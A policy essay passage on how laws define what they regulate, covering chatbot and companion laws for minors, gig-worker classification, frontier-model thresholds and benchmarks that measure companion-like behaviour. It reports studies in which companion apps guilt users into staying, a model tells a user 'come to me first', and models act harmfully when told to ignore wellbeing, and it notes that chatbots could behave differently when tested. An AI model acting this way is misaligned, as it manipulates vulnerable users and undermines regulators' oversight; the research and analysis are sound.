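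### A duty to anyone under 18

A technology-neutral rule for companion systems might read:

> Anyone who, in the course of business, offers emotional support to a person under 18 by automated means must tell that person that no human is replying, must direct them to human help if they mention suicide or self-harm, and must not discourage them from confiding in other people.

This text doesn't mention AI, chatbots or companions. It would apply as follows:

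| Service | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| The study helper, when it asks a girl about her parents' separation | Yes, whatever its maker sells it as |
| A general-purpose assistant that comforts a boy after a quarrel | Yes, in that conversation |
| A mood diary that answers "sad" with a message somebody wrote in advance | Yes, although it contains no AI |
| A school system that texts every pupil "Good luck, we believe in you" before exams | Doubtful |
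| A helpline volunteer who sends replies drafted by a chatbot | Doubtful |

The study helper's maker couldn't avoid this duty by changing its advertising or adding a homework mode. Because the rule applies to conduct, the company could avoid it only by no longer offering emotional support to minors, which a legislator might welcome.

But "emotional support" now needs defining. A tutor that writes "You've got this!" after a wrong answer might be offering it, and a company could call the same message "study motivation". A drafter could list the behaviours that count, but would face the same problems as New York's lists. "By automated means" is also open to dispute, because a company could hire people to click "send" on messages written by a model, like the human veneer that Yew and colleagues describe. Removing "by automated means" would bring in school counsellors and youth clubs, for whom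 the duty to say that no human is replying would make no sense.

These disputes stay small because the duty is light. A company unsure whether its messages count as emotional support can add a notice and a helpline number for less than it would cost to argue. If the law instead banned automated emotional support for minors, companies would contest "emotional support" as hard as they now contest "companion".

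### Rights that don't depend on employment status

A recent treaty on platform work takes a similar approach. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted it at its annual conference on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers "regardless of their classification of status in employment". Countries that ratify it must protect these workers' health and let them leave dangerous work. Workers may also ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a significant decision against them.

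Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a labour rights organisation, argues that this avoids making all protection depend on a label that companies can easily manipulate. However, the most expensive protection still depends on that label, because the treaty guarantees the minimum wage and the repayment of expenses only to employees. Governments need only consider extending the wage guarantee to everyone else.

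De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, points out that social security may have a similar gap, because the treaty guarantees platform workers only what other workers with the same status receive. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks the treaty at least keeps a contract from determining that status, because governments must look mainly at the facts of the work.

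The treaty also covers only platforms that organise or facilitate work, which De Stefano reads as excluding websites that simply carry job advertisements. Uber could therefore leave the treaty's scope if it stopped matching drivers with passengers, setting fares and rating drivers, but these functions make up most of the service it sells.

The treaty takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it can't apply anywhere before June 2027. Among governments, only the United States and New Zealand voted against it.

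### Minimum pay without reclassification

Several American cities and states have set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers without making them employees. New York City did this first, followed by Seattle. California's Proposition 22 also sets minimum pay.

| Place | Minimum pay | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2026 | $0.70 a minute plus $1.63 a mile, and at least $6.12 a trip | With a passenger |
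| Minnesota, from December 2024 | $0.31 a minute plus $1.28 a mile on average, and at least $5 a trip | With a passenger |
| New York State, by settlement | $26 an hour on average | From accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger |

The Seattle figures come from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Compensation Requirements*, the Minnesota figures from the Minnesota Star Tribune (2024), and the New York figures from News From The States, a news service. A Seattle driver must receive at least $18.65 for a trip of five miles and fifteen minutes. Under Minnesota's rates, the same trip comes to $11.05.

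Uber gains nothing under these laws by calling a driver independent, so the dispute shifts to pay rates and which minutes count. If a driver in New York State is logged in for an hour but spends only 35 minutes between accepting trips and dropping off passengers, the settlement guarantees her about $15. Seattle tried to address this in its pay formula, which NerdWallet's *Gig Drivers Want a Minimum Wage. Here's How That's Going for Them* describes as designed to give drivers the equivalent of the city's minimum wage after expenses.

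Minneapolis wanted Uber and Lyft to pay drivers at least $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute, according to Fortune (2024). At those rates, the same trip would have paid $14.65. Both companies threatened to leave over the proposal. The statewide deal that followed set the lower rates and barred cities from making their own rules on drivers' pay, News From The States reported.

California, Illinois and Massachusetts now also let rideshare drivers form unions without becoming employees, and Massachusetts certified the first such union in May 2026, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

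### What counts as a harm

A law that regulates uses or harms must define them precisely, just as other laws must define systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses above a certain size to assess any AI system that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. But the bill defined "decision" so broadly that it might have covered a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. It might also have covered an employer that used a chatbot to help write the job description.

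"Harm" can be equally hard to define. A law against causing "psychological harm" to minors would have to specify whether depending on a chatbot harms a girl who says it makes her happy. If she became depressed, a court would also have to distinguish the chatbot's effect from that of her parents' separation. A drafter can avoid most of these problems by naming a narrow act, such as encouraging suicide, which a saved conversation can prove. The study helper could comply with that rule and still gradually replace the girl's friends.

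A rule that applies only after harm occurs comes too late for frontier models. Many harmful uses of AI are already crimes, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, but a model may learn deception during training, before it has any users, and the people who use it later would have little chance of noticing. Legislators who want developers to look for such behaviour before release have to decide which developers must do so, which requires a threshold for the company or the model.

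## Whether definitions survive lobbying and exemptions

The ABC test is the hardest employment test for a platform company to pass by redesigning its app, yet AB 5, the statute that extended it, bound Uber and Lyft for less than a year. AB 5 took effect on January 1, 2020. The companies didn't find a way to pass the test, but they paid for a campaign to change the law, and Proposition 22 replaced AB 5 for app-based drivers on December 16.

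A company that can persuade legislators to change a definition does not need to find a way around it. Legislators may weaken the definition itself, or keep it and add exemptions until the law covers little that matters. California's employment law and the chatbot laws of 2026 contain examples of both.

### AB 5 and its exempt occupations

AB 5 exempted dozens of occupations when the legislature passed it in September 2019. Doctors, dentists, lawyers, architects, engineers and accountants needed little more than their licences to qualify. Graphic designers and marketing consultants also had to show signs of independence, such as negotiating their own rates. For most of these people, an exemption only meant that the older *Borello* test decided whether they were contractors, so a clinic that closely supervised a doctor might still be her employer.

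Some exemptions covered workers the test did not fit. A freelance journalist who writes for ten magazines fails prong B with every one of them, because publishing articles is each magazine's usual business. But she chooses her subjects, negotiates her fees and does not depend on any one client for her living. AB 5 exempted freelance journalists only up to 35 submissions a year to the same publication, a limit that a weekly columnist would exceed in early September.

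A follow-up law, AB 2257, removed the limit in September 2020. Writers, editors and photographers could stay freelance if they had a written contract setting out pay and rights, worked mostly away from the client's premises and remained free to work for others. Clients also couldn't use them to replace an employee doing the same work at the same volume, so a magazine couldn't dismiss its staff writers and hire them back as freelancers. AB 2257 also exempted translators, home inspectors and many people who make recorded music.

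The exemption for newspaper carriers is harder to defend. Publishers won a one-year delay for them in 2019, and the legislature extended it twice, to 2025. A carrier takes the publisher's product to the publisher's subscribers, much as a Dynamex courier delivered parcels to Dynamex's customers. Publishers argued that struggling newspapers couldn't afford to employ their carriers, which may have been true but has no bearing on whether the carriers were in business for themselves.

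Companies left out of an exemption could also use it to argue against the law. AB 5 exempted agencies that refer customers to dog walkers, tutors and furniture assemblers, if the agencies met a list of conditions. Uber and the delivery company Postmates sued, arguing that it was irrational to let a dog-walking app qualify but not a delivery app. In *Olson v. California*, a panel of federal appeals judges allowed the claim to proceed in 2023. A larger panel of the same court rejected it in 2024, because legislators could reasonably have thought misclassification was a bigger problem in transport and delivery. AB 2257 had widened the referral exemption but expressly excluded delivery, courier and transportation services.

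### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash pledged $90 million for a ballot measure in August 2019, before AB 5 had passed. Instacart and Postmates later joined them. The campaign raised about $200 million, then a record for a California ballot measure, while its opponents raised roughly $20 million. On November 3, 2020, about 59 percent of voters approved the measure.

Proposition 22 makes an app-based driver a contractor if the company meets four conditions. It may not set the driver's hours, require her to accept any particular request, stop her from working for rival apps or stop her from taking other jobs. Uber did not have to change its business to meet these conditions, because its drivers already chose their hours and could use Lyft's app. Texas's 2017 ride-hailing law had used a similar list and also required a written agreement that the driver was independent.

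In return, the companies had to guarantee drivers 120 percent of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, but only for "engaged" time, which runs from accepting a trip to completing it. They also had to insure drivers against accidents at work and contribute to health insurance for those with at least 15 engaged hours a week.

Suppose a driver in 2021 was logged in for 40 hours and engaged for 24 of them, and drove 600 miles, 400 of them while engaged. Proposition 22 guaranteed her 24 × $16.80 plus 400 × $0.30, or about $523. The state minimum wage for large employers was $14, so as an employee paid for all 40 hours and reimbursed for every mile at the federal mileage rate of 56 cents, she would have received at least 40 × $14 plus 600 × $0.56, or $896. Fares could have brought her above either minimum, and an employer might not have let her log in whenever she liked.

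The measure also restricts how the legislature can amend it. Amendments must further the measure's purpose and pass each house by a seven-eighths vote, a higher threshold than the two-thirds needed to propose an amendment to the state constitution.

Drivers and the Service Employees International Union challenged the measure in *Castellanos v. State of California*. They argued that voters couldn't take a group of workers out of the workers' compensation system because the state constitution gives the legislature power over that system "unlimited by any provision" of the constitution. A trial judge agreed in 2021 and declared the whole measure unenforceable. An appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and in July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule that drivers are contractors, holding that voters share the legislature's power to make law on workers' compensation.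 The court did not decide what would happen if the legislature voted to give drivers workers' compensation.

The appeals court did strike out a clause that treated any law on collective bargaining for drivers as an amendment needing a seven-eighths vote in the legislature. The ruling helped clear the way for the later California law that lets drivers form unions.

Proposition 22 is a clear case of an exemption bought by the companies the law targeted, even though voters approved it by a wide margin and many drivers wanted to keep their flexible hours. Its conditions describe the business Uber already ran, whereas AB 2257's conditions test whether a freelancer is independent.

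### "Marketplace contractor" laws

In other states, platforms went through legislatures instead of using a ballot measure. Handy, an app for booking cleaners and repair workers, backed bills that created a new category, the "marketplace contractor". Arizona passed an early version in 2016, and Tennessee, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky and Utah were among the states that followed in 2018.

These laws typically classify a worker who finds customers through an app as a contractor if she may choose her hours, may use other apps and has signed an agreement calling her independent. The courts in *Borello* and *People v. Uber* gave such agreements little or no weight, but under these laws a company can meet part of the test by having workers sign one.

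### Six chatbot bills with the same exemptions

In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. The bills closely followed a law that Oregon had just passed, with some additions. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could leave some popular products from companies such as Meta and Google outside the rules. The bills also limited who could sue, with the strictest allowing only the state attorney general to do so, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child.

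The texts support Transformer's suspicion that the bills had a common source. Colorado's first draft listed six exemptions:

- chatbots "primarily designed and marketed" for developers or researchers
- a feature within another program that is not itself a conversational service
- chatbots limited to a narrow topic
- chatbots designed and marketed mainly for businesses
- voice assistants for consumer devices
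- tools that a business uses only internally

The Hawaii Senate's version, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, contained the same six in the same order and almost the same words. Nebraska and Idaho also enacted all six in that order, with additions of their own.

Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative and two business groups as supporters of the bill at the February hearing, and no opponents. Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* lists Google as a supporter, along with the state's health and education departments. Transformer found that Google had also supported Arizona's bill, and that a Google representative suggested changes to the text of Hawaii's bill at a hearing in March.

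NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (September 2026) reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to the drafting of many state bills, and that companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products. NPR concluded that some of the laws enacted in 2026 would exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots.

Supplying text to legislators is ordinary lobbying, and the industry's critics do it too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, consumer groups circulated a model bill that would treat chatbots as products and set standards for liability. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it. The main question about a supplied definition is which systems it leaves out.

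### The industry's reasons

Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemption for embedded chatbots, but there is a reasonable case for one. Without an exemption, a spreadsheet program with a help assistant, or a recipe website that answers questions about egg substitutes, might need a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Those duties would protect few people, and the reminders could become so common that users ignored them.

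Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill and that Google was simply "consistent on what they want to see". The group's main concern in Hawaii was that the bill could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data. Bagchi said there was no way to verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy.

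Companies also didn't support everything in these bills. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026), writing for NetChoice, another trade group, called disclosure, crisis protocols and limits on sexual content for minors thoughtful ideas but said Hawaii's bill went too far.

Limits on lawsuits matter to the industry because people are already suing AI developers. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Companies say letting individuals sue under the new laws would encourage frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that attorneys general may lack the staff and money to enforce the laws alone.

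### What four states enacted

NPR's conclusion seems to conflict with the lawyers' survey by Tobey and colleagues, which describes the laws in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska as broader than most. The difference is largely because these laws have both broad opening definitions and broad exemptions.

The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* covers AI software open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", but lists nine exemptions. The exemption for embedded chatbots applies to any "feature within another software application" that is not itself a conversational service, however the chatbot behaves.

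Nebraska uses the same opening definition and seven exemptions. Transformer had expected the state's bill to die in committee. Instead, legislators added it to a bill protecting farmers' data, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026). The governor approved the combined act, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), on April 14. The committee had added an exemption for customer service.

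Colorado's legislators argued over the embedded exemption for months. The House removed it in its April 20 version of the bill, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). That version also tightened the exemptions for narrow-topic chatbots and voice assistants, which applied only if the software couldn't produce sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide.

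On May 5 a Senate committee restored the embedded exemption with limits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover features of social media platforms or anything "designed to simulate emotional companionship". The same amendment loosened the exemption for voice assistants, requiring only that they not encourage conversation about suicide. The Senate adopted four more amendments on the floor before the governor signed the act on May 29.

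Hawaii took the opposite approach and ended with a narrower law. Its House deleted all six exemptions and kept the broad opening definition, so the bill would have covered nearly every public chatbot. A conference committee of both chambers then replaced the definition. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists the change but gives no specific reason for it and does not name anyone who asked for it.

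The final act, Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers only an "AI companion", which it defines in words close to New York's 2025 law. A system therefore counts only if its maker designed it to do all three things on New York's list. Tobey and colleagues identify Hawaii as the only one of twelve states without exemptions for business or narrow uses, but its definition excludes far more chatbots than most exemptions would.

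| Product | Idaho and Nebraska | Colorado, in the Senate committee's wording | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone assistant, such as the ChatGPT or Claude app | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless its maker designed it to do all three things |
| The same kind of assistant inside an email program | Exempt | Exempt, unless designed for companionship | Not covered, with the same exception |
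| Chatbot inside a social network | Exempt | Covered | Covered only if designed to do all three |
| Voice assistant on a phone | Exempt | Exempt, if it can't produce sexual content or encourage talk of suicide | Covered only if designed to do all three |
| Friend app that remembers users and asks how they feel | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The study helper, as a chat window inside a flashcard app | Exempt | Covered, if the state can prove it was designed to encourage dependence | Covered, until its maker drops one of the three behaviours |

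NPR's description therefore fits Hawaii best and Colorado least well, although Hawaii excludes the popular assistants through its definition rather than an exemption. In Idaho and Nebraska, the description is right about assistants built into email, search and social media, but wrong about stand-alone apps unless a court accepts that an app like ChatGPT "primarily" does something other than converse.

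The exemptions also mean that one company can owe different duties for the same model. The Idaho act requires Google to have a protocol for mentions of suicide when a fourteen-year-old talks to Gemini in its own app, but not when she talks to a Gemini assistant inside her email.

### Who counts as a minor

A second definition limits the protection for children. Most of the extra duties in Idaho and Nebraska apply only to "minor account holders", so they don't protect a child who uses a chatbot without logging in. They also apply only if the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age. Jaisimha called this kind of provision a "technical loophole".

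Hawaii's final act refers to users instead of account holders, but defines a user as somebody with an account or profile. Its legislature said it wanted to avoid making companies collect identity documents. Colorado accepted more of that burden. According to the Colorado General Assembly, companies must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate ages, and their duties extend to minors without accounts.

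The penalties affect how much an exemption is worth. Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) sets civil penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per company, although actual damages can go higher. Nebraska also caps civil penalties at $500,000. A company the size of Google could easily pay that, so it probably values the exemption more for sparing it changes to dozens of products and for giving other states a text to copy. The Colorado House raised the penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful output separately, so 200 unlawful messages could cost $1 million. This makes Colorado's limits on the embedded exemption much more important.

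### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's legislators narrowed SB 1047's definition of a frontier model in June 2024, after startup founders, investors and open-source developers complained that the bill would reach them. They dropped an alternative test based on a model's expected performance and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the cost threshold as reassurance for small companies.

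Besides protecting startups, the cost floor raised the effective threshold from 10^26 operations to about 1.4 × 10^26 at Heim and Koessler's prices. If computing became half as expensive, that threshold would double to about 2.9 × 10^26.

In August Wiener made further changes, several at the request of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's requests mostly concerned the duties the bill imposed and enforcement before any harm had occurred. Another August amendment narrowed coverage by excluding companies that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model.

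Opponents had pressed for a narrower definition, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### What the RAISE Act lost and gained

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definition. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she presented the result as a common standard with California. Companies had a clear interest in one set of rules for both states. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also announced that it would campaign against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

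The 2026 amendments substituted California's definitions. They removed both the clause on distilled models and the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million, and they replaced spending on compute with revenue as the measure of a large developer. Using Heim and Koessler's prices again, the changes pull in different directions:

| Case | Original act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
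| A company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| A new laboratory with almost no revenue trains a model with 10^27 operations for $700 million | Large developer | Frontier developer with lighter duties |
| A company distils a covered frontier model into a smaller one, spending $20 million on compute | The smaller model is a frontier model | The smaller model is not a frontier model |

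The first change improved the definition, since a model doesn't become safer because its developer paid less for chips. The loss of the distillation clause matters more, because it puts most distilled models outside the act. The clause may have disappeared without anyone arguing against it specifically. Legislators who adopt another state's definitions whole also adopt its omissions, and California never had a distillation clause.

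### Which exemptions swallow a definition

An industry exemption does little harm if that industry was never the problem. AB 5 exempted dentists, for example, but Uber could not restructure itself to qualify. An exemption defeats the law's purpose when it covers the industry that prompted the law, as Proposition 22 did for companies like Uber.

Exemptions based on a product's main purpose are easier to qualify for, because the company writes the advertising and chooses the other features. Similar wording can also narrow a law's definition. Iowa's *Senate File 2417*, as introduced, covered only AI with the "primary purpose" of simulating conversation, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that the product's primary purpose is to help people with tasks.

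The exemption for embedded chatbots is the widest, because it depends only on where the chatbot is. To fall outside New York's 2025 definition, the study helper's maker has to remove the chatbot's unprompted emotional questions, which are worth $300,000 a year. In Idaho, it could keep the questions, the memory and the late-night messages by building a plain flashcard app around the chatbot, perhaps for $150,000. Companies are also building assistants into more of their products for ordinary commercial reasons, so the exemption will cover a growing share of conversations even if no company sets out to use it.

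Colorado's committee improved the exemption by adding conditions on the feature's behaviour and the kind of platform, much as AB 2257 did for freelancers. An email program's writing assistant can stay exempt, but a social network can't exempt its chatbot by placing it beside the photos. The companionship condition still depends on what the maker designed the feature to do, so the problem of proving purpose returns. A drafter could replace that condition with facts a tester can check, such as whether the feature remembers users' personal troubles or asks about them.

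Exempting small companies does the least damage where a few large companies have most of the users. It is riskier for frontier models, because a company's revenue or training costs are a poor guide to what its model can do. Small companies also have a better argument for this exemption than for any other, since a suicide protocol or a yearly audit costs them more per customer. A drafter can address that argument by keeping small companies inside the definition but requiring less of them, as California's SB 53 does for smaller frontier developers.

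## Whether behaviour can be measured well enough to decide coverage

If a law covers chatbots that seek a personal relationship with their users, a regulator needs a way to test whether a particular chatbot does. The test should give similar results whoever runs it, and a company shouldn't be able to pass by making its chatbot behave differently during testing. Researchers have published several such tests since 2025. They are fairly good at showing which of two chatbots behaves more like a companion, but much worse at showing whether either has crossed a fixed threshold, which a legal definition usually requires.

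### Replies to a single message

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) draws on 53 Reddit posts in which people described their bonds with chatbots, and identifies behaviours in them such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to other people. Language models then wrote 368 test messages covering 31 of these behaviours. Four general-purpose models (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) each answered every message once. Another model, Qwen-3, graded the replies for traits that encourage companionship, such as claiming to have feelings, and traits that set boundaries, such as directing the user to other people.

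All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Claude was the most likely to resist when a user treated it as a friend or partner, but it set boundaries as rarely as Gemma-3 when a user mentioned loneliness or grief. Whoever chooses the test messages therefore has a large influence on the result.

The study used only one grader and one reply per message, so it couldn't show how much the grades would vary. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same measures with three graders, each choosing low, medium or high. All three chose different labels in about 1.6 percent of cases, compared with the 22 percent expected by chance. This is encouraging, but it doesn't count the cases in which two graders agreed and the third did not.

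An earlier test shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 messages to 14 models, now several generations old, to look for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was "user retention", which means trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user. The messages for this category asked for friendship directly, so they tested what a model would do on request and not what it does by default. Three models graded the same replies:

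| Model that replied | Share of replies showing user retention, graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 42% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| Average of all 14 | 49% | 73% | 77% |

If a law covered every model that sought friendship in more than half its replies, GPT-4 would be covered according to two graders but not the third. Llama 3 70B would be covered according to all three.

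Kran and colleagues also had three people grade 1,680 replies. On user retention, the models agreed with the human graders in 81 to 88 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Values in that range are usually considered substantial. On sycophancy, meaning dishonest agreement with the user, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.73, depending on the grader.

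### Saying goodbye to six companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested finished products, as a regulator would have to. They held 200 short conversations with each of six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's messages. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

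| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a wellness app | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31 percent. The two coders agreed almost perfectly (at least 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement), but they were judging a single reply at a known moment, which is much easier than judging whether a whole conversation was too affectionate.

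The behaviour also affects how long people stay. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a test companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those told that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say stayed for 98 seconds. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

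A regulator could copy this method with little labour. At two minutes per reply, two coders would need about 13 hours between them to grade 200 conversations with one app. That sample would easily distinguish Replika from Flourish, but borderline apps need a larger one. If a law set its threshold at 10 percent, Chai's 13.5 percent would be inconclusive, because with 200 conversations the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 18 percent. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take about 1,100 conversations.

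The method also leaves open which version of a product to test. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A company could reply that a possessive "boyfriend" is one user's creation and doesn't represent the app.

### Longer conversations and disagreeing graders

A chatbot that acts impersonally at first may act more like a person after an hour. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four AI systems for 14 human-like behaviours over several exchanges. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) later reported in *CoMPASS* that, for nine of the 14, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange.

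Singh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to simulate four adults, including a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models. In some conversations, the simulated user became steadily more affectionate or dependent, or increasingly treated the chatbot as a person. In a control version, the user did none of this. One Grok model replied "Yes, come to me first" when a user began relying on it for decisions.

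Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 graded the 800 conversations on a scale from 0 (the reply maintains boundaries) to 3 (it actively encourages attachment).

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 as grader | GPT-5.2 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all replies | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| Average when the user showed no attachment | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest-scoring model compared with the lowest | 7.1 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
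| Statistically significant increases under pressure, out of 24 comparisons | 22 | 12 |

The graders ranked the eight models in almost the same order. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest scores to the two models from its own maker, Anthropic, but favouritism is an unlikely explanation because GPT-5.2 ranked the models similarly. The graders' scores differed greatly in size, however. A law that covered every chatbot with an average above 1 would cover none of the eight if it used Claude's grades, because the highest average was 0.99. GPT-5.2's grades averaged above 1 even when the user showed no attachment.

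The likely cause is one clause in the grading instructions. It required graders to score ordinary sympathy towards a distressed user as 1 rather than 0, but only when grading the signs of dependency. GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to everything. A company's lawyers would have good reason to argue over such a clause, since it could decide whether the law covers their client.

The graders also agreed less about individual conversations. Across all the conversations, the correlation between their rankings was 0.80, but within a single model's conversations it averaged 0.47. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing products than to proving that a company broke the law in one conversation.

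*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reduce the problem. It used graders from three companies and a statistical model that adjusts for each grader's severity. Its rankings of 28 chatbots held up well when the test was repeated in Chinese and in English. But the test measured how good a companion each chatbot was, including whether it could challenge a user tactfully, and models built for role-play finished near the bottom. If a regulator used this score to decide coverage, some of the most obvious companions would barely qualify.

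*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) compares an automated grader with human experts. It uses 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, including teenage and adult versions of the same situations. Teenage users matter here because most companion laws aim to protect minors, whom Singh and colleagues left out. The ten models avoided the harmful behaviours in 53 percent of the tests for them. In the conversations that experts reviewed, the grader agreed with most of the experts 83 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.67.

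An error rate like that matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a law covers any chatbot that professes affection in more than 10 percent of test conversations, and one chatbot really does so in 4 percent. The grader is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the behaviour is present. It correctly flags 3.6 percent of the conversations and wrongly flags another 9.6 percent:

0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.132

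The measured rate is 13.2 percent, so the law covers the chatbot by mistake. Running more conversations wouldn't help, because the grader would keep making the same error. If people grade a sample by hand, though, the regulator can estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct the total:

(0.132 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04

The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rate on every product. A grader that mistakes politeness for affection will make more errors on a polite chatbot.

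### What instructions do to the score

Most of these studies tested the underlying models, but people use products built on them. Companies usually give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions the user doesn't see. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test chatbot products because the products' system prompts were private.

Instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Built In reported that Building Humane Technology tested 15 models with its HumaneBench. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, most did better when told to protect users' wellbeing, but two-thirds behaved harmfully when told to disregard it. Only four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, held up under that instruction.

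For commercial reasons, companies already write instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an industry partner wrote two personas for a chatbot platform. One was meant to be "deeply relational" and nurturing, and the other was meant to avoid "unnecessary emotional processing". If a law covered only the first, the company could avoid the law by replacing a few paragraphs of text.

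A model's measured behaviour also depends on the user's messages. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) tested five ways of prompting models. Technical questions mostly drew replies that set boundaries, while emotional ones drew a great deal of empathy. A company that wanted to avoid coverage would choose technical questions if it could design the test.

A developer can also adjust the model itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made Llama 3.1 70B warmer or colder by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions that sought a relationship made people sadder when conversations ended, but the study found no benefit to their psychological or social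 health after a month.

In this experiment, people became most attached to a moderately warm model and less attached to an extremely warm one, so a law that covered only the most effusive chatbots could miss the ones that create the most attachment. Letting the model see earlier conversations made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found it, although several companion laws treat memory as a sign of a companion. This is a reason not to rely on memory alone, but drafters still have reason to consider it, because a month of short chats may be too little for memory to matter.

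Ordinary updates also change the score. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose by almost one point a year. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar trend in real conversations, which became more human-like because the chatbot's messages changed, not the users'. Some human-like language appeared in 47 percent of the chatbot's messages, but most of those only used words such as "I". Only about 4 percent of all its messages did something to build a relationship, such as saying sorry for what the user was going through. A definition that counted any human-like language would catch more than ten times as many messages as one that counted relationship-building.

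A regulator should test the product as customers receive it, with its system prompt and default settings, and repeat the test after major updates. Testers would also have to hide who they are, because a chatbot company could give colder replies to accounts it suspected of belonging to a regulator, much as Uber used its Greyball tool to evade officials.

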